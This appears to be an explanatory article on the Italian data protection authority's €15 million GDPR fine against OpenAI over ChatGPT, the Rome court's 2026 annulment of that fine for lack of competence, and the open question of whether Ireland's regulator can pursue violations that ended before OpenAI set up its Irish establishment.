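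| Violation | Fine | Share of total | Gravity, according to the Garante |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal basis identified before training, too little information about the use of data, no age checks | €9,000,000 | 60% | High |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign as ordered in April 2023 | €5,680,000 | 38% | High |
| Failure to report the leak to the Garante | €320,000 | 2% | Low |

The Garante rated the reporting failure as low in severity for several reasons. The leak had potentially affected only 440 people in Italy, involved ordinary personal data rather than special categories such as health information, and came from a bug in an open-source library. OpenAI had quickly suspended the service, fixed the bug and helped to repair the library. It had also notified one authority, though the wrong one.

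The violations in the first row of the table affected far more people. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the Garante thought OpenAI might have collected training data about almost anyone in the country whose information was on the public web.

The GDPR allows a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to report a breach. For OpenAI the limit was about €19 million, so the Garante's €320,000 fine was less than 2% of the maximum.

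The Garante did not fine OpenAI for letting the leak happen. Its final order lists Article 32, on the security of processing, among the violations, but this is almost certainly a mistake for Article 33. The Garante had not charged OpenAI with breaking Article 32, and it named Article 33 when it calculated the €320,000.

OpenAI denied negligence. It said it had not expected ChatGPT to become a major consumer service, that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, and that many data protection authorities had sent it questions at the same time. The Garante answered that a company must comply with the GDPR before it starts processing personal data, whether or not its product succeeds, and that a lack of resources does not excuse violations. The regulator considered all the violations negligent rather than deliberate.

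The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within sixty days, but it went to court.

### Completed and continuing violations

By November 2024 the DPC had been OpenAI's lead authority for more than eight months, so the Garante had to explain why it could still fine the company. It argued that it remained competent for violations OpenAI had completed before 15 February 2024. It referred the continuing ones to the DPC, including the charge that ChatGPT produced false information about people, and left the DPC to decide whether legitimate interest was a valid legal basis for training.

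The failure to report the leak fits this division fairly well, because the deadline passed on 23 March 2023. But the GDPR requires a company that notifies late to explain the delay, so OpenAI arguably still owed the Garante a notice after that date.

The division works less well for the other violations. The Garante treated those on legal basis, information and age checks as completed on the day ChatGPT launched, but when it assessed how serious they were, it treated them as lasting until 30 March 2023.

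### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds in Rome's court of first instance. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026 the court accepted the first ground, that the Garante was not competent (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026).

The GDPR has no explicit rule for when a company gains its first EU establishment while a national authority is already pursuing a case against it. The judge, Damiana Colla, therefore turned to Opinion 8/2019 of the European Data Protection Board, adopted at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The opinion is not binding, but Colla treated it as an authoritative guide. The Board wrote that a pending case passes to the authority of the country where the company has its new establishment, unless the first authority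 has already made a final decision.

Colla therefore held that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but should have transferred it to Ireland once the DPC became the lead authority the next month. The Garante had not yet made a final decision.

The Garante relied on paragraph 16 of the same opinion, where the Board wrote that the questions before it concerned "mainly" continuing violations. The Garante took this to mean that completed violations stayed with the original authority. Colla rejected this reading because "mainly" does not mean "only". In her view, the Board was just describing where the problem arises most often, since a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long violation than a short one.

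She also objected to the distinction itself. A court has to settle which authority is competent before it looks at the merits, but the Garante's test would require it to examine each violation first to see whether it was over. Several authorities could also end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here. The date of the final decision is easier to establish than whether a violation has ended, which is not always clear.

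The Garante's other main argument was that the rules in force at the time of a violation should apply. Colla answered that the rules had not changed but the facts had, because OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU. She also found that none of the exceptions for national authorities, such as those for urgent measures and purely local cases, allowed the Garante to act on its own. She added that other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

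The court annulled the entire decision, including the order for a new information campaign, and left each side to pay its own costs because the legal questions were new. It did not rule on the other nine grounds, including one on the duty to report the leak, so OpenAI did not win on its claim that notifying Ireland's DPC was enough. The judgment is consistent with the Garante's position on this point, since Colla treated the DPC as the lead authority only from 15 February 2024, almost eleven months after OpenAI had notified it.

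### Can Ireland punish the earlier violations?

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, object mainly that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. The DPC became the lead authority because of OpenAI's Irish establishment, and they doubt that this gives it power over violations that ended before the establishment existed. If it does not, nobody can punish those violations.

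According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court annulled the charge that OpenAI had failed to give notice of the leak, without addressing whether Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) could pursue it. The deadline for that notice had passed the day before OpenAI formed its Irish company.

Christakis and Monga warn that other companies could benefit in the same way. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set one up and had it recognised a month before an authority issued a fine, that fine and all the other pending cases would fail.

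There is no direct evidence that OpenAI set up its Irish company to escape the Italian case. OpenAI said it had begun the work before the leak. The privacy policy that took effect on 15 February 2024 was dated 15 December 2023, six weeks before the Garante brought its charges. But the Garante's inquiry had already been running for months by that December, so the dates do not rule out that motive.

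ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) is more favourable to the judgment. The law firm accepts that the Garante's position had some logic but gives great weight to other authorities' transfer of their files. It expects the DPC to deal with the alleged violations, including the one over the leak. It also considers the judgment consistent with earlier case law, since Italy's supreme court had upheld the Garante's powers in two cases where there was a company or a stable organisation in Italy. Those cases are weak support, because if a presence in Italy were always necessary, the Garante could not have opened its case against OpenAI, yet Colla found that it had done so lawfully.

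The Garante's distinction had some support at European level. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Board's task force on ChatGPT noted in May 2024 that national authorities should transfer pending cases on "continuing or continuous" infringements to the lead authority, but did not say the same of completed infringements.

Christakis and Monga write that the court removed the distinction without examining it, which is unfair because Colla gave several reasons for rejecting it. Her reading of the opinion is also plausible, since the Board referred to any pending case. But she did not answer their main objection, and a clear rule about who takes over a case does little good if the new authority cannot punish the violation. Christakis and Monga suggest that the question may have to go to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

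### After the judgment

The Garante could appeal to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione. In March 2026 it said it could not yet decide whether to do so, because the lower court had not published its reasons. The lower court published them on 28 May, and in June PPC Land still described an appeal as possible. No appeal has been publicly reported since, though the Garante may have filed one.

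There is also no public sign of an Irish inquiry into the leak. The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Annual Report 2025* lists new inquiries, but none into OpenAI. The DPC could have opened one in another year, or it could be handling the Italian file without a formal inquiry.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) said on 4 December 2026, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, that it had been in contact with several global technology companies for which it is the lead authority. These may include OpenAI, but the subject was AI agents, personalised tools and model training, not past data breaches.

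### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's fine of 3.6 million won, about €2,500, is the only known penalty for the leak that still stands. Like the €320,000 in Italy, it concerned only the reporting of the leak. The Italian amount was more than a hundred times larger, although the leak potentially affected fewer people in Italy than in South Korea.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked OpenAI about the incident in 2023 as part of a wider demand for information. It has not announced any penalty over the leak.
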